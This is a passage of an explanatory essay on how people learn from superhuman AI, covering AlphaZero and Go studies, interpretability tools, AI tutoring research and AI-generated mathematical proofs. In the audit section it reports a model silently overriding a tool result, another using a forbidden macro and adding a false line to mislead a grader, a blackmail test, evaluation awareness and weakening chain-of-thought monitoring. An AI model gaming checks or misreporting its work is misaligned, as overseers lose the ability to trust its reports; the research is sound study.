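The last filter was for novelty. There was some reason to expect unfamiliar ideas, because in one late layer the activations from AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for grandmasters' games. The researchers tried to rebuild each concept vector from a limited number of the human directions, and then from the same number of AlphaZero's:

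novelty = (error using human directions) − (error using AlphaZero's directions)

The researchers kept a concept only if this score was positive for every number of directions they tried. That removed another 27.1%, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates. A positive score shows that a concept is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones, but not that people lack the concept, since they might know it well and rarely play it.

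### From a vector to the board

One of the surviving vectors led to a position with White to play its ninth move. The grandmaster who saw it moved a bishop to e3, a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero moved the bishop further along the same diagonal, to g5, where Black can drive it away with a pawn move to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3 anyway, so White seems to have gained nothing.

The pawn on h6, however, leaves Black's king more exposed. Four moves later in AlphaZero's line, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. White comes out better, even though players usually count a queen as nine points and those two pieces as six. White would be losing if the pawn were not on h6.

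In another position for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares to sacrifice a pawn sheltering its own king. The grandmaster also missed this plan and, after seeing it, called the queen move useful but the pawn advance "not natural".

Schut and colleagues describe the common idea as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to achieve long-term or preventive goals, often by improving the placement of pieces. They admit that this description may not capture the idea and that the connection between the two positions is not immediately clear. When they compared the vector with named concepts, they found links to controlling space and recapturing pieces, which are part of many plans. Even so, the grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two.

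### Four grandmasters

All four participants were current or former world champions. In the first phase, each player looked for the best moves in positions illustrating three or four concepts, with four positions per concept. In the second, they studied the same positions alongside AlphaZero's continuations. In the third, they tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts or told the players which positions belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

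| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The published change for the fourth grandmaster is 6 points, which would fit 7 out of 16. The grandmasters' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Each grandmaster studied different concepts, so the table can't show who learned best.

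Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least eight rises in ten changes would happen about one time in 18. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call the gain statistically significant. The standard error looks too small, because 13 whole-number changes with this average and this pattern of rises and falls must have a standard error of at least 0.3.

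The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. The researchers compared their student networks with others trained on random AlphaZero positions, but they didn't have a comparison group of grandmasters who studied random positions. The grandmasters may have learned only that the answers to these puzzles tend to be surprising, and looked harder for surprising moves the second time. Schut and colleagues doubt that this explains much, because players at this level routinely search for moves that aren't obvious. They still call the study a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would require a larger one.

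The results are modest evidence that the best human players can learn some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar ideas. They are a poor guide to how many, because the filters kept only concepts that a weaker network could pick up from a small set of examples. Schut and colleagues also avoided having to put the concepts into words. They taught with examples, partly because descriptions might fail and partly because chess players already learn from examples.

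### Professional Go players after 2016

Go offers far more data on what people learn from a superhuman program, but none of it comes from a controlled experiment. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. In March 2016 AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, beat the champion Lee Sedol, and in 2017 strong programs became available for anyone to download.

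Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, rated more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. They used a superhuman program called KataGo to calculate a Decision Quality Index:

DQI = 100 − (W_AI − W_human)

W_AI is the estimated percentage chance of winning after KataGo's recommended move, and W_human is the estimated chance after the professional's move. If these are 55% and 52%, the index is 97.

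The index changed little between 1950 and 2016, then rose sharply. To see where the gain came from, the researchers separated out the novel move in each game, the first move that made the game differ from every earlier game on record. Novel moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60. Before AlphaGo, a novel move was on average 0.61 points worse than other moves, and afterwards only 0.09 points worse.

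A gain of this size is small for a single move, but each player makes about 30 of the first 60 moves. *Computers and chess masters* describes a separate analysis by Choi's group, in which the improvement levelled off at about two percentage points in under two years. Younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

Players could have achieved this by memorising the programs' moves. Shin and colleagues tested that explanation in several ways:

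- They removed the 40% or so of human moves that matched KataGo's choice. The remaining moves still improved.
- They looked at later moves. By move 21, 99% of games had left all recorded sequences, yet moves 21 to 50 improved as well.
- They looked at replies to an opponent who had just departed from the program's recommended play, when a memorised sequence would no longer apply. These replies also improved.
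- They added 600,000 moves from games between AI players to the record, dated just before 2016, so that a copied move would no longer count as new. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

These tests make it unlikely that players only memorised whole sequences. They are weaker evidence that players didn't copy smaller patterns, because a board that is new as a whole can still have a familiar arrangement in one corner. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that agreement between professionals and a program similar to AlphaGo's successor rose steeply after 2017, which suggests that copying does happen. Players probably did some of both.

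Professional Go players seem to have needed to see a program's evaluations as well as its moves to learn from it. AlphaGo's developers published its games, but for a year and a half people could see only its moves, not the evaluations behind them. The open-source program Leela Zero, released in October 2017, let players see its estimated chance of winning in any position and how it would answer a move it hadn't recommended. In *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, Shin, Kim and Kim (2020) analysed 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals and found that the players improved after Leela Zero arrived, but not meaningfully from AlphaGo's moves alone.

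Shin, Kim and Kim take this as evidence that explanations matter for learning. But Leela Zero also let every player practice against it whenever they liked, and that might have been enough. *Computers and chess masters* mentions a natural experiment with something closer to a control group. Korean players doing military service, who had no access to such programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers did. This strengthens the case that the programs caused the improvement, but it doesn't show how much came from explanations and how much from practice.

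Some measures of play changed less suddenly. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) compared the opening moves of 118,348 games from 1600 to 2024 and found that AI disrupted them only modestly and briefly. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly the fates of different areas of the board depend on each other. When this value is high, a single move can affect several unsettled fights at once.

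Professionals now sustain positions with higher values than they used to, closer to those in strong programs' games. Cerioli and colleagues attribute this to AI, but the rise began around 2008, eight years before AlphaGo. They note that the first programs to use a newer kind of search appeared around then. Those programs were not superhuman, so something else may have started the trend. Players' error rates still rise as fights accumulate, which suggests they have learned to enter complicated positions faster than they have learned to handle them.

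### A teacher that adapts to the learner

AlphaZero's example positions and Leela Zero's estimates were the same for everyone. A human teacher would notice what a student had failed to grasp and change the lesson. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that language models do the same when they explain themselves. Over many turns of conversation, the model would work out what the person knows and where they are confused, and use this to choose what to explain next, including things the person didn't think to ask about. The person would also come to understand the model better.

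The teaching strategy comes from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that people learn best from tasks slightly beyond what they can do alone but within reach with guidance. Kim and colleagues propose using it and give the hypothetical example of a version of AlphaZero that can talk. It might find that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with long-term positioning, then set puzzles that build from there to a new concept and answer questions along the way.

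Kim and colleagues accept that the method is a poor choice for auditing a model that may be deceptive, because a conversation can miss important behaviour and a dishonest model could steer it. They recommend methods that examine the model's internals directly for high-stakes safety work. They also suggest combining the two approaches by questioning a model while altering its activations, since a lying model would have to keep its story consistent with what researchers can see. Another reason for caution is that a human simulator needs the same detailed picture of what a person believes.

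Testing the method is difficult too. The person's replies shape the explanation, so no two people receive the same one, and researchers can't easily repeat an experiment or change one thing at a time. Kim and colleagues think language models could partly stand in for people. They would judge the method by practical results, such as whether a developer fixes a faulty model sooner.

A field experiment in Turkish high schools shows that judging an AI tool by practice marks instead of a later exam can reverse the conclusion about whether it helps students learn. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and co-authors gave some students an ordinary chatbot for mathematics practice, others a tutoring version that offered hints instead of answers, and a third group neither. Practice marks rose by 48% with the ordinary chatbot and 127% with the tutor. In a later exam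 without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had one, while the tutor group did about as well as the students who had practised without AI.

### New words for a machine's concepts

A teacher and student also need a way to refer to an idea that has no name. Kim and colleagues point to neologism learning as a step towards this. Researchers add a new word to a language model's vocabulary and train only the list of numbers that represents it, using examples of the concept the word should stand for. A word for "machine good", for instance, would stand for the model's own idea of a good answer, which may differ from a person's. People could then use the word in requests or ask the model what it means.

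Later in 2025, Hewitt and co-authors reported in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* that their new words could control whether a model flattered the user, gave incorrect answers or wrote at a certain length. The model could also define the words. It defined the one for incorrect answers as a lack of complete, coherent or meaningful answers. To test a definition, the researchers put it into a prompt in place of the new word and checked whether the model behaved the same way.

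Some definitions passed even though a human reader would see no connection between the words and the behaviour. The false names in NLA explanations can mislead in a similar way. A person may therefore learn nothing, or something false, from a definition that works on the model.

The trained concepts were also ones people already understand, and the experiments measured how models behaved, not what people learned. A new word gives people a convenient way to refer to a superhuman concept, but they would still have to learn what it means, perhaps from examples, as the grandmasters did.

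### When explanations don't help

Most people who see an AI system's explanation are trying to finish a task, not learn a new concept. Eric Chu studied whether interpretability methods help people work with AI, and concludes in a short note, *Preparing for superintelligent AI tutors*, that "they aren't very useful."

The project was probably the randomised trial that Chu published in 2020 with Deb Roy and Jacob Andreas, who also worked on the neuralese translator. Participants guessed people's ages from photographs of their faces, and seeing a model's prediction made them more accurate. Adding a heat map as an explanation made no significant difference to their accuracy or their trust in the model, even when the heat map was random. This suggests that participants were probably not using the heat maps.

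In his note, Chu distinguishes this kind of collaboration from tutoring, where the model is better at the task than the person and tries to teach the person how to do it. He became more interested in tutoring but found few tasks to test it on. Chess was one of the obvious candidates.

Explanations can also leave people overconfident. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. After writing out, step by step, how each one works, the participants lowered their ratings. Rozenblit and Keil named the effect the illusion of explanatory depth.

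In a 2024 *Nature* article, Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett argue that scientists who rely on AI may have illusions of understanding. Scientists may think they understand a phenomenon more deeply than they do because a model predicts it well. They may also believe they are considering every hypothesis when they are considering only those that AI tools can test, or treat a tool as free of any point of view. The article doesn't report an experiment, but it identifies a risk for AI translators, which is that a fluent explanation could make readers stop asking questions too early.

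A small study from October 2026 found something similar in office work. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, gave 20 professionals at a large technology company half an hour and an AI agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The data didn't record who had left, and the instructions stated this. Unless participants intervened, the agent made up the missing answers from certain facts about each employee, then "predicted" them from the same facts, so the resulting accuracy of over 90% was meaningless. Of the 15 participants who trained a model, 11 submitted work with this flaw.

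Afterwards, the researchers asked participants what they had built and whether they knew about the missing data and the circular prediction. The seven who understood their work best had completed 30.4% of the task on average, compared with 76.1% for the eleven who understood it least. Two designers finished everything but could answer none of the questions. The eight participants with more data science experience averaged 51% for understanding, compared with 22% for the others, though three of the eight scored zero. Participants who trusted AI more at the outset were more confident in their results, but their results were no better.

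The deadline may have caused much of the trade-off. Reading and questioning the agent's work takes time, and the original version of the task allowed several days. Ma and colleagues also let participants choose how to work instead of assigning them at random, and they present the findings as hypotheses for larger studies.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a January 2026 paper by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, reports a randomised trial in which 52 programmers completed tasks with a software library that was new to them. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a later quiz about the library, while those without one averaged 67%.

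The agent in the October study wrote readable code and ordinary English about a familiar kind of problem. So even a translator that turned a model's thinking into plain language would depend on people having the time and some of the skill to examine what it wrote.

### How far people's understanding has moved

The measured gains come from chess, Go and retinal photographs. Their sizes can't be compared, because one is a share of puzzles solved, another a change in the chance of winning and the third a number of standard deviations. In all three fields, people could quickly check whether an answer was right, using the program's evaluation or a patient's record. Most fields where people would want a translator lack this feedback. The learners were also professionals who had spent years on the subject.

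Choosing AlphaZero's move in a new position meets two of the levels of success for a translator, because it means both using AlphaZero's idea and predicting what it will do. The grandmasters did this in fewer than half of the test positions. None of these studies tested whether people could find and correct a fault in the machine.

None of these experiments used an AI translator. The ophthalmologists learned differences that researchers had put into words, while the chess and Go players learned from moves, continuations and winning chances. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) expresses hope that people will learn faster now that some game-playing models can explain their moves in English.

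A small extension of the AlphaZero study could test whether a translator's explanations help people learn. One group of strong players would study the example positions alone, a second would also read the translator's explanations, and a third would instead read equally fluent explanations written for different positions. If the second group did best on new positions, the explanations would have taught them something. If the third group did as well as the second, the content of the explanations would not have helped.

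## Observations from model audits and AI mathematics

In the chess and Go studies, researchers could compare each answer with a superhuman program's. People auditing a new AI model have no such answer key, and neither do mathematicians reading a proof that no person wrote. They have to look for other evidence that would be unlikely if an explanation were wrong.

### Replies in the wrong language

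Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used natural language autoencoders (NLAs) to investigate why early versions of the model sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language. In one case, the model answered in Russian when the user had mentioned vodka. It still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", and the NLA's explanations referred to Russian at tokens before that word, so the mention of vodka did not seem to be the cause. According to the explanations, the model had picked up on faint cues and treated the user as a Russian speaker writing in English.

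Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then counted the languages that the explanations mentioned in five such conversations, each with a different language. The explanations mentioned the language of the eventual reply well before the model started using it and hardly mentioned other foreign languages, so the NLA wasn't mentioning foreign languages at random. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer still in the original language, which would have taught the model to guess the user's "real" language. They later found such examples.

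The faulty training examples are the audit's best-confirmed finding, because anyone with access to the training data can inspect them without trusting the NLA. Finding them doesn't show that the NLA's explanations were right in every respect, since a translator that described the computation wrongly but led people to the right part of the training data would have been just as useful for finding them. To be sure that the examples caused the behaviour, someone would have to remove them, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour stopped.

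### An answer from before the tool ran

In another test, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem by running code. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, despite instructions to report results accurately. An auditor could interpret this as deception, a well-meant correction or a failure to read the tool's output.

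The NLA's explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and later used that answer. To check this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature inside a network contributes to a particular output. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model was still reading the problem. The early answer influenced the reply more than the tool's result did, though both contributed. The graph therefore supports the NLA's explanations.

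It is harder to establish whether the model meant to deceive anyone. The explanations mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model was registering the mismatch, since a plan to deceive should have shown up earlier. That reading is reasonable, but it relies on the NLA not having missed an earlier thought. The graph traces only numbers, so it does not show what the model intended.

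The same difficulty came up with Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model. In a task that prohibited macros (shortcuts that stand for longer pieces of code), it used one anyway and added a line to its script stating that it had used none. The NLA's explanations described the line as a trick to mislead the grader. The line is clearly false, but the evidence for the motive comes mainly from the NLA. The earlier experiment with odd and even numbers makes the motive plausible, because a different Claude model in that experiment responded to a reward without ever mentioning the reward.

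### Signs that a model suspects a test

Safety tests are useful only if a model behaves in them roughly as it would in ordinary use. One of Anthropic's tests checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer called Kyle after learning that he is about to replace it and is having an affair. In one run, Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail him, and it never mentioned in its written reasoning that this might be a test. However, the NLA's explanations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

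To measure how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from the model's replies in each conversation and ran the NLA on them. Another model then judged whether each explanation referred to a test. The researchers counted a conversation as "aware" if at least one of its 50 explanations did. Two of them graded 186 explanations by hand and found 97% agreement with the judging model.

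More than 5% of conversations counted as aware on 10 of the 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned a test in its own words. By comparison, 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions (4%) counted as aware, and both were about designing tests.

The 5% line is easy to cross because a single token is enough. If the method wrongly detected awareness at one token in every 1,000, the share of conversations it flagged by mistake would be

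1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05

or 5%. The coding sessions suggest that false alarms are rarer than this, but 50 sessions is a small sample. Readings only slightly above 5% therefore deserve little weight.

Nobody can look up what the model believed, so the researchers tested whether the readings changed as expected. They altered the model's activations along a direction associated with being tested. Pushing towards it raised the readings on all six evaluations they tried, and pushing away lowered them. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests. A multiple-choice chemistry question, for instance, became a message from someone who had just analysed a compound in the lab. The readings fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

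These checks don't fully rule out a simpler explanation, that the verbalizer supplies the idea of a test itself. It began as a copy of Opus 4.6, so it may recognise an exam question from the activation. Making the question more realistic would make it harder for the verbalizer to recognise, too. When researchers add a direction to the activations, the NLA reads the altered activations, so a higher reading may only show that it can detect what they added. The drop after they pushed the activations the opposite way is more informative, because it suggests that the original readings depended on something already there. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the readings only to compare evaluations or conditions, since a reading of 20% doesn't mean that the model thinks it is in a test 20% of the time.

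In the blackmail test, the NLA also detected the model's suspicions less often than the model stated them in its own words. This was partly due to sampling, since the model voiced its suspicion in a short passage of a reply thousands of tokens long. But the explanations for tokens right beside that passage didn't mention a test either, which sampling can't explain. A low reading is therefore poor evidence that a model is unaware of being tested.

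### The model's own written reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text is the translation people rely on most, because it is already in ordinary language and doesn't require a second model to produce it. Developers can read it or have another AI system scan it for signs of misbehaviour.

One sensible reason to trust a model's written reasoning is that a network can do only so much calculation while producing one token, so on a long problem it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. This doesn't apply to anything the model can work out without writing it down. Rewarding a model for correct answers also doesn't specifically train it to make its reasoning complete or easy to follow.

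In September 2026 OpenAI said that written reasoning had become less dependable for monitoring in GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model. One company's statement about one model doesn't establish a trend, but it is worrying, partly because a developer has little to gain from admitting this and partly because people most need to follow the reasoning of the most capable models.

Anthropic's audit shows how written reasoning can mislead. In the evaluations where only the NLA picked up signs of awareness, the written reasoning may have left something out. Reasoning can also be correct without determining the answer. On some problems, Opus 4.6 repeatedly calculated the correct answer, such as 24, and then gave a wrong one, such as 48. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that the model had memorised training problems with incorrect answers. In the blackmail test, however, the written reasoning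 revealed more than the NLA, so auditors have good reason to use both.

Even dependable reasoning can be too long to read. In September 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents wrote about 130 billion tokens while working on a single mathematical problem. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, reading all of that would take

130,000,000,000 × 0.75 / 250 = 390,000,000 minutes

or about 740 years without a break. Mathematicians don't need to read it all, because a proof can stand on its own without any record of how someone found it. They do need to be able to follow the proof.

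### What a proof checker guarantees

The problem concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as air and water move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts out smooth can reach infinite speed in a finite time, at which point the equations would no longer describe a real fluid. This question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each one.

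OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that a fluid can speed up without limit if a smooth outside force acts on it, a version of the problem that the official statement includes. The proof describes a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches, moving ever faster while its energy stays finite. The successful group of about 10,000 agents took 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours producing and checking a version of the proof in Lean.

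Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A very short Lean proof looks like this:

`theorem two_plus_two : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl`

The part before `:=` is mostly the claim, and the part after it is the proof. Here `rfl` makes Lean compute both sides and confirm that they are the same. In a longer proof, a small program at Lean's core checks that every step follows from the rules of logic, the definitions and earlier results. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the steps, so people can accept a proof from an AI system they don't trust. In practice, Lean thus works somewhat like the verifier in an interactive proof, and its check likewise doesn't explain why the result is true.

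Lean guarantees only that the claim as written follows from the definitions as written. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose someone wrote it in Lean but accidentally defined "prime" to include every odd number. Lean would accept a trivial proof, since any even number is 1 plus an odd number, but the real conjecture would still be unproven. A person has to read the claim and its definitions to rule out such mistakes.

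Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team showed in October that the Lean code for the Navier–Stokes proof doesn't correspond to the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, so the result probably stands, and OpenAI said that its models may have found two distinct proofs. Even if the paper is correct, it isn't a faithful explanation of the proof that Lean checked.

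### The release of 722 manuscripts

By 21 September the same internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, and its progress had surprised the company's mathematicians. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, which it sorted into 372 families of related results. They include claims about famous problems, such as a partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed.

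Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model attempted roughly 4,000 problems and a typical result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a version of OpenAI's chatbot. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland thinks OpenAI should also publish the problems the model failed to solve. Without them, outsiders can't tell what kinds of problems it tends to fail on.

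About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If each of the 372 families has one main result, that is about 156 results. OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and warned that results without a Lean proof could contain mistakes. Sutherland expects most of them to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

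Within a day of the release, OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 more. Reports differ on who found the sign error. Infobae credits outside experts, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems. These 17 papers make up 2.4% of the release, but that figure covers only the errors people found quickly, so it is weak evidence of how many remain.

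Mathematicians also criticized the writing. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the manuscripts AI slop, although Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, thought the ones he looked at were better at citing other people's work. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected it.

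She also asked ChatGPT about the release, and it called at least one of the high-profile results "a serious hallucination". That is little reason to reject the result, because the chatbot ran a weaker model than the one that wrote the manuscripts. The debate experiments also showed that a general verdict helps much less than a specific objection that people can check.

### Accepting proofs that people don't yet understand

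Later claims had stronger checks but even fewer readers. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, rests on sound mathematics. Proving this is one half of another Millennium problem. OpenAI had convened a committee of five outside physicists, who said on 10 November that they were satisfied.

Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the physicists checked whether the Lean version addressed the right problem. They published that version, which has about a million lines of code, but not the 1,147-page proof in ordinary mathematical language, which they "do not claim to fully understand". To accept the result, they had to understand the problem but could leave checking the argument to the computer.

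On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge chose the approach, and Claude supplied key steps that Alpöge said he didn't yet fully understand. He warned that his own summary of those steps "might make zero sense". James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told the *New York Times* that he was 98% or 99% certain the proof was correct.

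It is less clear what outsiders had confirmed by the end of November. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* states that specialists in computer-checked mathematics had certified the Riemann proof. The same newspaper's *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster* states that nobody outside the team had yet reported checking that the claim in the code is the actual Riemann hypothesis. Both could be true, because the specialists could have rerun the code without checking that.

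On the same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed that a fluid can also reach infinite speed without an outside force. No outsider had checked that proof, and it depended on a numerical certificate that they hadn't released. As for OpenAI's version with a force, the Clay Mathematics Institute said only that someone had "apparently" solved the problem. Its rules require a long review before it awards a prize.

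### The dispute over the four-colour theorem

Mathematicians argued about a similar case in the 1970s. The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two regions with a common border match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a computer's help. They considered the smallest map that would need five colours, if any did. It had to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 small arrangements of regions. For each arrangement, the computer showed that any map containing it could be reduced to a smaller one whose four-colouring would give a four-colouring of the original. So a smallest map that needs five colours can't exist.

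No person could check all the cases by hand. Heidari and Mohseni (2026) recount in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* that mathematicians debated whether Appel and Haken had proved the four color theorem or only shown it to be true. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that people who accepted the result were partly trusting a machine, much as they would trust the outcome of an experiment.

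In 2005 the computer scientist Georges Gonthier announced a version of the proof of the four colour theorem that a proof checker had verified in full. This removed most of the remaining doubt about whether the theorem was true. But it did not help people understand why four colours are enough, because the argument still went through the cases one by one.

Heidari and Mohseni think mathematicians came to accept the original proof partly because people had designed its strategy and could understand both the strategy and the program. That is why the proof can be described in a paragraph. Some AI proofs may have no strategy that people understand. The Yang–Mills proof is a partial exception, because it builds on techniques that the mathematician Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem statement, told Mint that ten Balabans would have finished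 the work by the 1990s.

### Making AI proofs readable

The most thorough way to make an AI proof understandable is for experts to rewrite it. When an OpenAI model disproved a long-standing conjecture about distances between points, outside mathematicians checked the proof and, OpenAI reports, wrote a companion paper explaining the argument and why it matters. OpenAI published ten results around the start of August. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* states that the company's staff helped prepare the manuscripts and Lean proofs for these results and took responsibility for their correctness.

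That is much harder to do for hundreds of results at once. If one expert needed two weeks to understand each of the 372 families, the whole release would take about 14 years of one person's work, which a large community could manage. But two weeks is 80 working hours, while each result took the equivalent of about three hours to produce. A backlog would keep growing unless reading became faster or the companies published less.

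AI-written explanations could make reading faster. In October OpenAI published shortened summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the 372 families, and people edited the paper on the Riemann hypothesis to make it easier to read.

An explanation of a proof is easier to check than an explanation of a model's thinking. If an AI system writes a clearer version of an argument, a mathematician can test each step, whether or not the model found the proof that way. An account of how the model found it might be a confabulation, though even then it could suggest a useful way to think about the problem. Mathematicians could apply the chess study's test to both kinds of explanation by reading one and then trying its method on a related problem they hadn't been able to solve before.

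Nine mathematicians, including Witten and the Fields medallists Timothy Gowers and Martin Hairer, formed the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), which advises AI companies without payment. It asked them to publish details such as the model, the prompts and the computing time, along with Lean proofs where possible. OpenAI followed some of this advice, but Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* notes that it didn't release the prompts or the computing time for each problem.

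In a statement quoted in Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*, the group also stressed that publication is only a first step towards human understanding and that its involvement doesn't validate the results. OpenAI has promised to pay for workshops and conferences on understanding them. The Association for Human Mathematics urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. But refusing to work with OpenAI wouldn't necessarily reduce the use of AI in the field. Epoch AI's *AI in math* found that the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August.

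### Whether reliable results are enough

Carter worried that AI would produce knowledge in concepts that people can't follow, and AI mathematics is the nearest example so far. One response is that this doesn't matter as long as the results are reliable. Scientists already depend on colleagues whose work they can't check, and on instruments and statistical software whose workings they couldn't reproduce. Heidari and Mohseni cite Ortmann for the view that relying on AI requires only established reliability. Insisting on understanding could also do serious harm, for example by delaying a cure.

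Heidari and Mohseni argue against this view even assuming that AI is more accurate and efficient than human scientists. They imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly without giving reasons. They think people should use its answers, but that a world that relied on it would lose the lasting understanding that people share and pass on, which is part of what science is for. No individual has to understand everything, as long as people can together explain scientific claims, challenge them and carry on the work without the machine.

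They argue that understanding is valuable in itself, that it lets people notice and correct failures, and that a society can't govern itself if it can't question the knowledge it acts on. They distinguish AI from earlier tools, such as the calculator and the telescope, because some group of people, such as the toolmakers, kept the understanding behind those tools. An AI system can take over both a task and the checking of it, leaving nobody with the understanding it replaces.

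The argument that understanding is valuable in itself won't persuade anyone who wants only the cure. The argument about correcting failures should persuade them, because people can't establish that an AI system is reliable in a new field if every check depends on AI. But as Heidari and Mohseni accept, this argument would be somewhat weaker if people could verify that AI systems were reliable and shared their aims. It is already weaker for a theorem that Lean has checked and whose statement experts have confirmed, because anyone can safely use such a theorem without understanding the proof.

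In mathematics, a better reply to the view that reliable results suffice is that a reliable answer may tell people very little. Physicists already trusted Yang–Mills theory because its predictions match experiments extremely well, and Witten doubts that the new proof will change how they work. They could gain mostly from the proof's ideas, which might help with other problems. This reply is less convincing when the answer is a surprise. In October OpenAI also claimed to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how fast computers can solve certain problems. If that is correct, computer scientists have learned something important before anyone reads the proof.

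In practice the two sides disagree less than they appear to. Heidari and Mohseni would let doctors use a treatment that works in clinical trials before anyone can explain it, as doctors did with general anaesthesia and still do with lithium. They would even let researchers skip the work of understanding in an emergency, under strict conditions. They ask scientists to keep an honest record by labelling each finding as "verified" or "understood" and saying when an argument relies on one that nobody understands. Scientists would work first on explaining the findings whose failure would do the most harm. The sign error that invalidated three papers shows why recording which results depend on which is useful. Heidari and Mohseni concede that all this takes resources away from finding new results.

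*Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) argues that developers should plan for human understanding from the start, even where AI systems check their own results perfectly well, because people would still need to understand their options to decide what they want and agree on priorities. How much they need to understand depends on their role. A materials scientist and a community representative, for example, could each understand a new technology well enough for their own purposes. The paper illustrates the approach only with hypothetical cases, so it isn't known how well it would work.

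Heidari and Mohseni suggest judging whether someone has understood a result by whether they can answer questions about the work without AI. Universities already use this test in oral examinations and job talks. By that standard, Alpöge doesn't yet understand all of the proof he announced, as he readily admitted.
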